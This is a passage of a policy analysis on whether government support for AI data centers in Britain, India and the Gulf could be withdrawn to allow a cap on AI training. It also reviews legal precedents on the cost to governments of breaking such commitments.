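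The institute kept testing dangerous models after its renaming, so the new name is weak evidence that the government had stopped caring about them. In 2026 it found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026). But the institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

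Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in the autumn of 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier model illegal. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit rather than facing a ban on training.

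Narayan's point about infrastructure will weaken if his government succeeds. OpenAI trained a leading model at its Abilene site, which had less power at the end of 2025 than a finished 500-megawatt campus would have.

In October the government sought narrower powers by proposing an amendment to its cyber security bill that would let it inspect AI companies, test their models and impose sanctions, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026). An AI developer could come under the law if an energy company or data center relied on its model.

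The government wants international agreement before any dedicated AI law and hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On December 6 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a frontier AI law and said testing before release should not be a legal duty. He feared companies would respond by withholding their newest models from Britain. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs a Commons committee, argues that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in the country.

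### Did support for data centers delay the bill?

Some evidence supports this. The delays to the bill began in the same months that the government adopted its growth plan. One department is now responsible for both AI policy and business. In August, Reynolds praised the Growth Zones, saying they were helping to reindustrialize the country, and in December rejected the law. According to EuropeanPowell, AI companies have hired 38 former ministers and senior officials since July 2024.

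Sunk costs don't explain the delay well, though. When ministers first postponed the bill, they had named one zone and builders had spent very little there. A duty to test models before release would also hardly reduce the value of a data center in Blyth, which could go on running approved models. And the government proposed its cyber security powers in the same month that it offered data centers more help.

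Dependence on American companies better explains the delay. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose models, so it needs American firms to supply models and to fill many of its data centers. Constantin reports that officials also worry that a new regulator could cost the AI Security Institute its early access to American tools. These worries would exist without the Growth Zones. As in the European Union, the same concern probably motivates both the support for data centers and the delay to the rules.

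Modest evidence supports Reynolds's fear of losing access. According to Smith, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain and 11 percent in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain has no counterpart to the EU's AI law. If that law explained the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would affect about one release in 25.

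More data centers might improve Britain's bargaining position. A company that had leased hundreds of megawatts there would lose money if it stopped serving British customers, so it might accept a testing law that it could reject today with little loss. More data centers would not guarantee access to American models, however, because a company could withhold a model from a data center in Britain as easily as from one abroad.

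## India: subsidized computing time and tax holidays

India's central government pays part of the cost of renting AI chips for Indian developers and researchers. It has also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047. Indian states add land, cheaper power and tax refunds. Andhra Pradesh, on the southeast coast, has promised Google up to ₹22,000 crore for a campus near Visakhapatnam.

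A crore is ten million, so Google's package is worth about $2.4 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar, the rate used below. That is more than twice the five-year budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national program that subsidizes the chips.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.15 billion. Of that, 44 percent was set aside for computing (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*).

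Private companies bid an hourly price for each type of chip, and the government approves suppliers at the lowest price. The suppliers own the chips and the data centers. Start-ups, researchers, students and public bodies apply for computing time, and the government pays up to 40 percent of an approved user's bill. "In effect, we have underwritten the market," the IT ministry's top official, S. Krishnan, said in Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute*.

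By March 2026 suppliers had offered 38,231 GPUs at an average subsidized price of about ₹65 an hour, or 72 cents, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Part of the saving comes from the bidding. The first bids averaged 42 percent below market prices, ministers told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2025).

The government has also ordered one large AI computer of its own, for a state data center in Delhi, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

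### What one developer pays

Sarvam AI, a start-up that builds models for Indian languages, received the largest early award. It got 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips from the supplier Yotta, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*. Over six months of continuous use, that comes to about 17.9 million chip-hours.

| | Per chip-hour | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Yotta's price | ₹138 | ₹246.7 crore ($27.4 million) |
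| State's share, 40 percent | ₹55 | ₹98.7 crore ($11.0 million) |
| Sarvam's share, 60 percent | ₹83 | ₹148.0 crore ($16.4 million) |

The same article reports that the government later offered to pay the full cost for start-ups building foundation models, the large general models that other products rely on. Under that offer, the state would have paid all ₹246.7 crore.

The government was set to take a stake of 1 to 2 percent in Sarvam in exchange for the subsidy, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation reported there, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. That is too little to sway national policy, but it would make the state part-owner of a company that a training cap could hurt.

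A cap could plausibly affect Sarvam. If Sarvam had used all its chip-hours for one training run, at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed, the run would have taken about 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, more than twice the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. But Sarvam has released several models, so each probably took much less.

### Low spending and idle chips

The mission has spent far less than planned. It spent ₹19 crore in the year to March 2025. The government budgeted ₹2,000 crore for the following year, cut that to ₹800 crore, and then set aside ₹1,000 crore for the year to March 2027, according to *India AI Mission* (2026), an analysis by the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. By February 9, 2026, the agency that runs the mission had received a total of ₹401 crore, 3.9 percent of the approved amount, according to a parliamentary reply cited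 on the website veda.ng.

The IndiaAI Mission has awarded far more in computing subsidies than it has paid out. *Number of Our Users*, on the mission's portal, lists about ₹1,326 crore in subsidies allocated to users.

Public bodies ran 78 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, and start-ups and small businesses ran 46. But more than 85 percent of the computing subsidy went to projects to build Indian generative models, including Sarvam's, according to Takshashila.

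Many of the chips are unused. Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) counted 15,114 chips in use out of around 40,000, with just over 300 users, and suggested that bureaucratic hurdles might be the reason. An Economic Times report cited by veda.ng put the number in use at 7,418. The government had approved 237 projects by August, but in October a senior official said there was "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

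### How quickly could the subsidy end?

Under the original design, the government could end the subsidy within months by approving no more projects, letting current ones run out and leaving the money out of the next budget. The cut from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore shows that officials can easily reduce the program partway through a year. But that cut probably reflected slow spending, so it is weak evidence of how users would react if the government took away computing time they already relied on.

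Model developers would lose the most money. Without the 40 percent subsidy, Sarvam's bill would have been two-thirds higher. A start-up that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars might be able to pay the difference, but a university laboratory probably could not. Suppliers would lose customers but could rent their chips to someone else.

Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the mission should spend more on data in Indian languages, because computing gets cheaper every year without public help. If so, ending the subsidy would also affect users less each year. But developers have tended to use cheaper computing to train bigger models, so their total bills may not fall.

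The government is now making the subsidy harder to end. After suppliers complained about idle chips, officials plan to buy five years of computing time in the latest bidding round, which covers 10,000 more GPUs, and hand it out as users apply. Two chips that an official gave as examples cost ₹57 and ₹168 an hour. If the government bought every hour at prices in that range, it would commit between ₹2,500 crore and ₹7,400 crore, compared with about ₹4,563 crore for the mission's whole computing budget.

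Users might pay part of that back, and "five years' worth" may not mean every hour. But the state would bear the risk that nobody wants the chips. As with the EU's promise to buy time at its gigafactories, a later government that capped training could still use the remaining hours for inference.

Officials also agreed to let suppliers sell computing time worldwide at commercial prices. That makes the subsidy easier to end, because a supplier with customers abroad depends less on the Indian state.

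### A tax holiday until 2047

A foreign company that runs its cloud service from servers in India might owe Indian tax on part of its worldwide profits. The national budget of February 2026 proposed to remove that risk for 21 tax years, from 2026–27 to 2046–47. Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026), a government explainer, sets out four conditions:

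- the government has formally listed the foreign company as eligible
- the company buys data center services from an Indian company
- the IT ministry has approved the data center
- the company serves Indian customers through an Indian reseller

India still taxes the Indian data center company and the reseller. Suppose a foreign cloud group owns the data center company, which spends ₹1,000 crore a year running its site. Under the proposal, tax officials would accept a declared profit of 15 percent of that cost, or ₹150 crore. At a corporate tax rate of about 25 percent, India would collect roughly ₹38 crore. It would collect nothing on the foreign parent's profit from selling the computing to customers abroad, however large.

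As with Virginia's sales tax exemption, the tax holiday's cost to the treasury is uncertain, because some companies would have put their servers elsewhere without it.

Much of the tax holiday's appeal is its length. Takshashila Institution's *Union Budget Proposes Tax Holiday for Global Cloud Services* (2026) says the aim is to make large investments easier to plan and less exposed to sudden tax changes. Investors in India have reason to worry about such changes, because in 2012 Parliament changed the law to tax certain corporate deals retroactively. Cairn Energy, a British oil company, won $1.2 billion in arbitration against India in 2020 and then persuaded a French court to freeze Indian state property in Paris. India repealed the retroactive tax in 2021 and agreed to refund what it had collected.

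A later parliament could still end the holiday for future years, because one parliament cannot bind the next. Ending it would be legally safer than taxing past profits, and India has ended many of the investment treaties that allowed claims like Cairn's. But it would also revive the bad reputation that the holiday was meant to repair.

### What Andhra Pradesh promised Google

Google announced a $15 billion investment in Visakhapatnam in October 2025. Andhra Pradesh's order covers ₹87,520 crore (about $9.7 billion) of it, for data centers with a combined capacity of more than 1 gigawatt. India's cloud data centers had a total capacity of about 1.3 gigawatts, according to a Press Information Bureau explainer. ETV Bharat's *Andhra Pradesh Offers Rs 22,000 Crore Incentives To Google's Raiden Infotech* (2025) lists the main terms of the incentives, which go to a Google subsidiary.

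| Support | Terms | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 480 acres at a 25 percent discount | None given |
| Equipment | State pays 10 percent of the cost, for 10 years | None given |
| Construction | Refund of the state's share of sales tax | ₹2,245 crore |
| Electricity | ₹1 off each kilowatt-hour, for up to 15 years | ₹4,800 crore |
| Property registration | No stamp duty or fees | None given |
| Whole package | | ₹22,000 crore |

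The package could cover a quarter of the investment described in the order. The electricity discount may run out sooner than it appears to, because a campus drawing 1 gigawatt around the clock would reach its limit in about five and a half years.

Google's partners also depend on these terms. The state agreed to transfer the 480 acres to a company in the Adani Group, the Indian conglomerate that is building the campus, and Google asked for its partners to share the incentives, according to Outlook Business' *Andhra Govt Allots 480 Acres for Adani-Google AI Data Centre in Visakhapatnam*. A later government that withdrew the terms would therefore confront one of India's most powerful business groups as well as an American company.

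The state has since approved more than 800 acres, also at a 25 percent discount, for another large Indian company, Reliance Industries, to build a data center in a neighboring district (Indian Infrastructure's *Andhra Pradesh government allots 800 acres to Reliance*).

### Water, wildlife and jobs

Visakhapatnam already rations water. It needs 480 million liters a day and receives 410 million, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Google's $19b India data centre project battles water, wildlife concerns* (2026; the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). Local campaigners object that the state has "guaranteed" Google's project water for 20 years. The state says the data centers will not use water meant for homes or rural areas, and Google says it will cool the servers with air.

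One group has asked the state's High Court to intervene over the strain on a nearby reservoir and the risk to a wildlife sanctuary 860 meters from the site. Another has filed three cases at India's environmental court to stop the work. Excavators were still clearing forest and farmland in October, according to New Vision's *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). The campus is due to open in 2028.

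Supporters expect the project to create up to 188,000 jobs. OpenAI predicts only 2,500 permanent jobs at its far larger Ohio campus, so nearly all of the 188,000 would have to be in construction or at other businesses.

### Could the state take its promises back?

Andhra Pradesh has tried to get out of a long-term commitment before. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister who brought in Google, also governed the state until 2019, and his administration signed long-term contracts for wind and solar power. His successor tried to renegotiate the prices, but in 2022 the High Court ordered the state's utilities to pay the contract prices.

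Incentives are less secure than contracts, but Indian courts sometimes enforce them too. In 1979 the Supreme Court held the state of Uttar Pradesh to a sales tax exemption that it had promised a factory. Later rulings have let governments withdraw incentives when the public interest is strong enough, and a serious danger from AI might be reason enough.

The land discount and the construction tax refund come early, so withdrawing them once the campus is running would save the state little. The state could still save money by ending the electricity discount, which would also stop if the campus closed.

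Most of the computing subsidy pays for building models, which a training cap would restrict, but the subsidy is easier to withdraw than the tax holiday. Although the tax holiday would last for decades, it covers cloud services in general, so India could cap training and still keep its tax promise. Google would have a stronger complaint if the state closed the campus altogether.

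## The Gulf: state-owned campuses built on American chips

In the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, the state or the ruling family owns the companies building the largest AI data centers. Both countries are spending their own money as well as seeking outside investment, whereas India and Britain mostly rely on attracting investors. But the two Gulf countries need chips from American companies, and the US government can block their export.

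Washington used this power to hold up deliveries for much of 2025. In July 2026 it exempted the UAE government and ten companies from needing a license for AI chips, but Saudi buyers still need one.

### The deals of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, he and the UAE's president, Mohamed bin Zayed, unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 will build the campus and American companies will help operate it. The two governments reserved its computing power for American hyperscalers and for approved cloud providers, and promised checks on who uses it.

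The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster for OpenAI. It costs $30 billion according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, and $37.9 billion according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. In return for American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in the data centers of OpenAI's American program, also called Stargate.

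The UAE had already pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. Saudi Arabia pledged up to $1 trillion, according to Phenomenal World (2026). The Emirati pledge averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the country's economic output, so both figures are closer to ambitions than to firm commitments.

The buyers wanted far more chips than American officials first approved. The figures for the UAE's original plan come from Middle East Eye. Most of the other figures come from *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), an analysis in Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy.

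| Buyer | Chips discussed in 2025 | Licensed by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| American-run sites in the UAE | 400,000 a year | Billions of dollars' worth |
| G42 | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 |
| Humain, Saudi Arabia | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 |

About 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data center. At that rate, the whole Abu Dhabi campus would need 1.75 million chips, equal to three and a half years of deliveries under the original plan. The chips allowed under G42's first license would have filled only half of Stargate UAE's 200-megawatt opening phase.

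### Who owns the projects

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Khazna, a G42 company, is developing Stargate UAE, and Epoch AI thinks G42 will probably own the chips there. Tahnoon also controls MGX, one of the original investors in the American Stargate project, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*.

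Humain, launched in May 2025, belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, and to the state oil company Aramco, which holds 49 percent. On November 8, 2026, the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

Up to $293 million of that is for chips that will use about 25 megawatts. The other $373 million is for substations and power lines that could support 1 gigawatt, or 40 times as much computing. If the US government refused Humain more chips, most of that grid capacity would go unused until other users needed it.

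### From licenses to a list of approved buyers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the US Commerce Department decide which sensitive products companies may sell abroad. A license allows a particular buyer to receive a stated quantity, and officials can attach conditions. Each new order therefore gives them another chance to refuse or to ask for something in return.

They took that chance in 2025. US officials worried that China could gain access to the chips and considered whether to sell directly to G42, according to Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. The first license, in October, did not include G42. The Commerce Department reportedly released chips only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its investment pledges.

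In November the department licensed up to 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The United States also used licenses to limit Chinese customers' remote use of data centers in the UAE. Humain received some of its chips in December. The UAE's first Nvidia shipment arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit, according to The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026).

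Two months later the department changed the system. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out a rule, effective July 10, that lets three groups in the UAE receive advanced AI chips without a license:

- government agencies, including the armed forces
- G42 and its cloud company, Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

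Washington no longer decides on each order from these buyers. Just Security concludes that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. But the exemption for G42 and Core42 ends on April 6, 2027, unless they become American companies by then. If it ends, they would have to apply again.

Everyone else in the UAE still needs a license. Egan, Leiter and colleagues write in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) that the buyer and every end user must be on the list, and that separate bans on dangerous uses and users still apply. Saudi Arabia and Israel did not get the same treatment, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026).

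### What is running in late 2026

Epoch AI listed no computing power at Stargate UAE on November 18, 2026. It projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for January 2028. The head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). Epoch AI's newest satellite image of the site is from November 2025, so its December estimate could easily be off by months.

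Humain's data centers with AMD chips were serving customers by the end of August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October, the company announced plans to add up to 84 megawatts with Nvidia, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The expansion would use about 27,000 GPUs, and Humain planned to install the first before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026).

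These are small numbers beside the 824 megawatts that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas.

### Missiles and a redesigned campus

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iranian missiles hit Amazon's Bahrain data centers again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. The company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

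Stargate UAE also became a target. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map purportedly showing its location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

Emirati officials have since been quietly revising the plan for the 5-gigawatt campus, six people told Reuters. The first gigawatt would stay at the current site, with more protection from air attack. The rest would probably become a network of data centers across the country, some underground. Officials are considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

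Dispersing data centers makes them harder to destroy, but it would also make a training cap harder to enforce. A military data center inside a mountain would be especially hard to inspect.

The war has also weakened the business case. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security modeled a six-month delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of the investment each year. Under those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. At that insurance rate, and using Epoch AI's estimate of the project's cost, insuring Stargate UAE alone would cost about $190 million a year.

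Neither government treated the war as a reason to pull back. In May, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said of American technology, "We are not hedging, we are not diversifying, we're doubling down on it." The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help during the war as one reason for the July rule.

### How binding are the deals?

The agreements between the United States and the Gulf states take several legal forms, and most of them commit Washington to very little.

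| Form | What it does | Example | How Washington could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Binds both countries under international law | None for AI chips | No treaty to end |
| Framework or memorandum | Records what the parties intend | The US-UAE AI partnership of May 2025 | Stop acting on it |
| License | Permits a particular export | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain | Revise, suspend or revoke it |
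| Regulation | Permits exports to listed buyers | The July 2026 rule | Publish a new rule |
| Commercial contract | Binds the companies that sign it | G42's contract to build the first 200 megawatts | Not a party, but can block the chips |

Nonbinding agreements can lead to firmer commitments. Humain and the National Infrastructure Fund signed a nonbinding framework in January 2026 for up to $1.2 billion of loans, and by November they had signed loan agreements for just over half that amount. Cisco joined Stargate UAE through a memorandum, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. But these commitments are between companies and lenders, and none obliges the United States to supply chips.

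The United States could also reverse the July rule quickly, because the 2018 law exempts export rules from the usual requirements for advance notice and public comment. The Commerce Department could remove G42 from the list as fast as it added it, and G42 would have much less legal protection than a Virginia data center company with a signed memorandum on its tax exemption.

### What each side would lose

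If a later US administration stopped chip exports to the Gulf to limit AI development, the first consequence could be a loss of Gulf investment. MGX has invested in the American Stargate project, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a role in a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). That loss would hurt AI companies more than the Treasury. Those companies would probably lobby against the policy, along with American firms that have data centers in the UAE.

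The UAE might also go back to Chinese suppliers. That threat is limited because Chinese chips have been less capable and harder to get in large numbers, and the UAE would also give up American models and services. The threat would be more credible if Washington refused chips permanently than if it delayed them for a year.

Finally, other countries would trust American supply less. The European Union's planned gigafactories will probably rely on American chips, and their backers would notice if Washington cut off a country it had just called a close partner. A limit that also applied to data centers in the United States would damage trust less, because it would be harder to see as a punishment.

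The Gulf states would lose more. Installed chips would keep working but would soon fall behind newer ones. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE cost $7.6 billion, which Abu Dhabi can afford to lose. The larger loss would be its plan to replace oil income with AI, along with some of the close ties to Washington it hoped the data centers would bring.

### Commitment or control?

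These deals may commit the United States to keep supplying chips, partly because Gulf funds help pay for American data centers and American companies are moving into Gulf ones. Each new data center gives more companies a reason to oppose a cutoff.

Trump's family also has a financial tie to Tahnoon. According to Senate Banking Democrats, interests linked to Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million four days before the inauguration. At least $187 million reportedly went to Trump family entities up front. The Democrats list ten later decisions that helped the UAE, including the November chip license. Their report is partisan, the order of events does not prove that the payment influenced any decision, and the White House has denied any conflict of interest. Any influence the tie has would not extend to the next president.

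The counterargument is that export controls let Washington change its mind at any time. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the July rule kept the license requirement and exempted only the listed recipients. The United States could also let a campus fall behind by refusing it replacement chips.

Just Security argues that the administration gave away control over computing power, a valuable asset, and got little in return. It also says the decision could be vulnerable if leadership in Washington changes.

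The record since 2025 suggests that officials have real legal control but may not want to use it. They kept G42 waiting for about a year. Emirati leaders grew frustrated, but they did not turn to China, and thousands of workers carried on building. Washington then gave up much of its leverage before Stargate UAE had opened. The wartime alliance and the promise of Emirati investment explain that decision better than sunk costs do, because little American money was at stake in the campus at that point.

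The exemption for G42 expires in April 2027. If G42 has not become an American company by then, officials will have to either let the exemption lapse or extend it for a campus that may already be serving OpenAI. Becoming an American company would bring G42 under closer US oversight, which could make a later limit on training easier to enforce.

The Gulf campuses also complicate any American cap on AI training, because a developer could try to move its largest runs to Abu Dhabi if the cap applied only inside the United States. Congress could prevent this by applying the cap to American companies wherever they operate, or by making compliance a condition of chip exports. Either would put pressure on relations with the UAE that a purely domestic rule would not.

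### What could stop a project without voters?

Texas Governor Greg Abbott paused data center approvals in the state while running for reelection. Gulf rulers do not stand for election, and residents have little freedom to organize against a project. Most UAE residents are foreign workers, who can lose their right to stay.

A lack of money could still stop a project. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Humain is preparing to sell shares and is seeking billions from outside investors while Saudi Arabia reins in its spending. Humain could also have difficulty securing customers. Outside shareholders would make the company less dependent on the state, but they would be another group with a reason to resist restraint.

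Electricity is a more distant limit. At full size, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The UAE could build more power plants, as it has before, but it would have to protect them from Iran. The country also relies on foreign engineers, who may prefer to work somewhere safer. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of the country's AI specialists studied in the UAE.

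The new Democratic Congress can hold hearings on the chip deals, but a law reversing the July rule would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Gulf rulers could stop a campus faster than any American governor, because no independent legislature can block them. Saudi Arabia has scaled back The Line, a 170-kilometer city that its crown prince had championed. Sudden restraint is therefore possible in the Gulf, but it depends on a few people deciding to act against their own investments. In the UAE, the national security adviser, who would be expected to warn the president about a dangerous AI system, also controls the company building the campus.

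## Which kinds of support are hardest to withdraw

Governments have found support for AI data centers easiest to withdraw when it was a yearly budget item or when nobody had started building. It is much harder to withdraw once it has led to a long contract, a power line or a finished campus. The Gulf states own much of what they support, while most other governments spend little and leave companies to build and pay for the data centers.

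| Case | Main support | Public money | Private money alongside it | End date | Who can end it | What ending it could trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate | Presidential endorsement | None announced | $500 billion goal | January 2029, with Trump's term | The president | Political embarrassment |
| US federal land | Leases and quick permits | None announced for construction at Paducah | Over $100 billion at Paducah | Set by each lease | The agency, within the lease terms | Claims for breach of contract |
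| US power | Cost recovery through bills, reactor loans | Up to $2.5 billion in loans for two reactors | Hard to separate from other utility spending | Up to 40 years or more | State commissions and FERC | Higher bills for other customers |
| Virginia | Sales tax exemption | $1.9 billion forgone in fiscal 2025 | About $80 billion in two years | 2035, or up to 2050 | Legislature and governor | Complaints of a broken promise |
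| Texas | Sales tax exemption, permits | $3.2 billion forgone over two years | $40 billion from Google alone | 20 years per data center | Legislature for the tax, governor for new permits | A dispute over existing recipients |
| European Union | Purchases of computing time | Up to €1 billion, at least matched by states | At least €20 billion hoped for | Five years after opening | EU and member states | Claims for unpaid purchases |
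| United Kingdom | Grid priority, cheaper power, a guarantee | £202 million guarantee | £10 billion at Blyth | Discounts reviewed in 2030 | Ministers | Lost council revenue |
| India | Computing subsidy, tax holiday, state incentives | $1.15 billion nationally, up to $2.4 billion in Andhra Pradesh | $15 billion from Google | Tax holiday ends in 2047 | Parliament and the state government | Lawsuits and doubts about India's promises |
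| The Gulf | State ownership, US chip exports | Saudi loans of up to $667 million, plus state-linked equity | Outside investors sought | G42's export exemption ends in April 2027 | Gulf rulers and Washington | Losses for the rulers' own companies |

The private sums are investments that companies have made, planned or announced. Companies would have made some of them without any help.

### Budget lines and private assets

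Direct funding usually ends unless a legislature approves it again every year or every few years. Governments can also cut it quickly. Britain's Labour government canceled the Edinburgh supercomputer within a month of taking office, and India cut its computing budget by 60 percent partway through a year. But a tax exemption continues by default. Virginia could end its exemption early only if both chambers and the governor agreed, and they did not.

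Some direct funding is also hard to stop. Lenders accept a loan guarantee because the government cannot withdraw it when the borrower gets into trouble. The EU and its member states will owe five years of payments for each gigafactory that opens.

Permits and grid connections cost the treasury almost nothing, but they can lead to very large private investments. Once a developer has used a permit to build a campus, revoking the permit would mean closing the campus. The federal government is mainly supplying land for the campus in Ohio, but SB Energy, OpenAI and Nvidia would all have reason to fight a limit on AI that made that campus less valuable.

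Where most of the money is private, the sunk costs belong mainly to investors, not the government. Officials may still hesitate to impose restraint because it would destroy wealth that they encouraged other people to create. This pressure depends on how much influence the owners have and how many voters would share their losses. State support adds most to the pressure when the campus would not have been built without it, as can be the case with a scarce grid connection or a chip export license.

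The timing of a withdrawal seems to matter at least as much as the form of support. Texas paused permits, the Energy Department rejected bids at Oak Ridge, and a judge halted the Boulder City data center. All three withdrew support with little trouble, but hardly any of the affected projects had been built.

### When a broken promise costs money

The leading American case on this question is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). It grew out of the 1980s crisis among savings and loan associations, or "thrifts", which took deposits and lent money for homes. Many failed. In 1985 the federal agency that insured their deposits had $4.55 billion in reserves, but closing every insolvent thrift would have cost an estimated $15.8 billion.

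Regulators instead persuaded healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. In return, they let the buyers count "supervisory goodwill" toward their required capital. Goodwill is the amount by which the price of a business exceeds the value of its identifiable assets. Congress banned this use of goodwill in 1989. Three thrifts that had relied on it sued, two of them after regulators had seized them for holding too little capital.

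The Supreme Court ruled for the thrifts by seven votes to two. Congress was free to change the law, but the government had to pay damages for breaking its contracts. The seven justices disagreed about why. Justice David Souter's opinion treated the contracts as agreements about who would bear the risk if the rules changed, so paying damages would not stop Congress from regulating. Justice Antonin Scalia thought courts should normally presume that a government has not promised to limit its own lawmaking, but that the government had unmistakably made such a promise here.

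The government had also invoked the sovereign acts doctrine, which usually protects it when a general law harms its contractors. Souter and two other justices refused to apply the doctrine because the 1989 law had largely helped the government get out of its own bad contracts.

The thrift regulators' promise was a form of enabling support. It appealed mainly because it required little cash at first, but it created a large liability later. An agency that has no money for a grant and instead promises a data center favorable rules could repeat that mistake.

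*Winstar* has limits. According to a Justice Department brief, a court of appeals later overturned an award to investors in another thrift and held that several of them could not sue because they were not intended beneficiaries of any contract with the government. Lenders and chip owners at a campus on federal land could face the same obstacle if only the developer had signed the lease.

### When regulation counts as taking property

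The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Courts apply this strictly when officials seize or occupy property, and much more loosely when a rule only limits how owners may use it. For most regulations, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations about the investment, and the kind of action the government took.

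Owners can lose most of a property's value under this test without being compensated. Kansas banned making alcohol in the 1880s, after Peter Mugler had built a brewery there. The brewery was worth $10,000 for making beer and at most $2,500 for anything else. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had banned an activity it considered harmful and had not taken his building.

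Owners have a stronger claim to compensation when a rule removes all economic use of their land, as the Supreme Court held in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). A cap on AI training would rarely do that, since the data center could still run inference. The Court also said that owners of movable property, such as business equipment, should expect that new rules might even make it worthless. This would help the government defend a cap, because most of a data center's value is in its chips.

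### Germany paid and closed its reactors anyway

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany decided to close all its nuclear plants by the end of 2022, only months after extending their operating lives. The plants' operators sued, and in 2016 the Constitutional Court upheld the phaseout but found that they deserved compensation for some of their losses. A 2018 law offered up to €1 billion. The court found the law inadequate in 2020, and the two sides settled in 2021.

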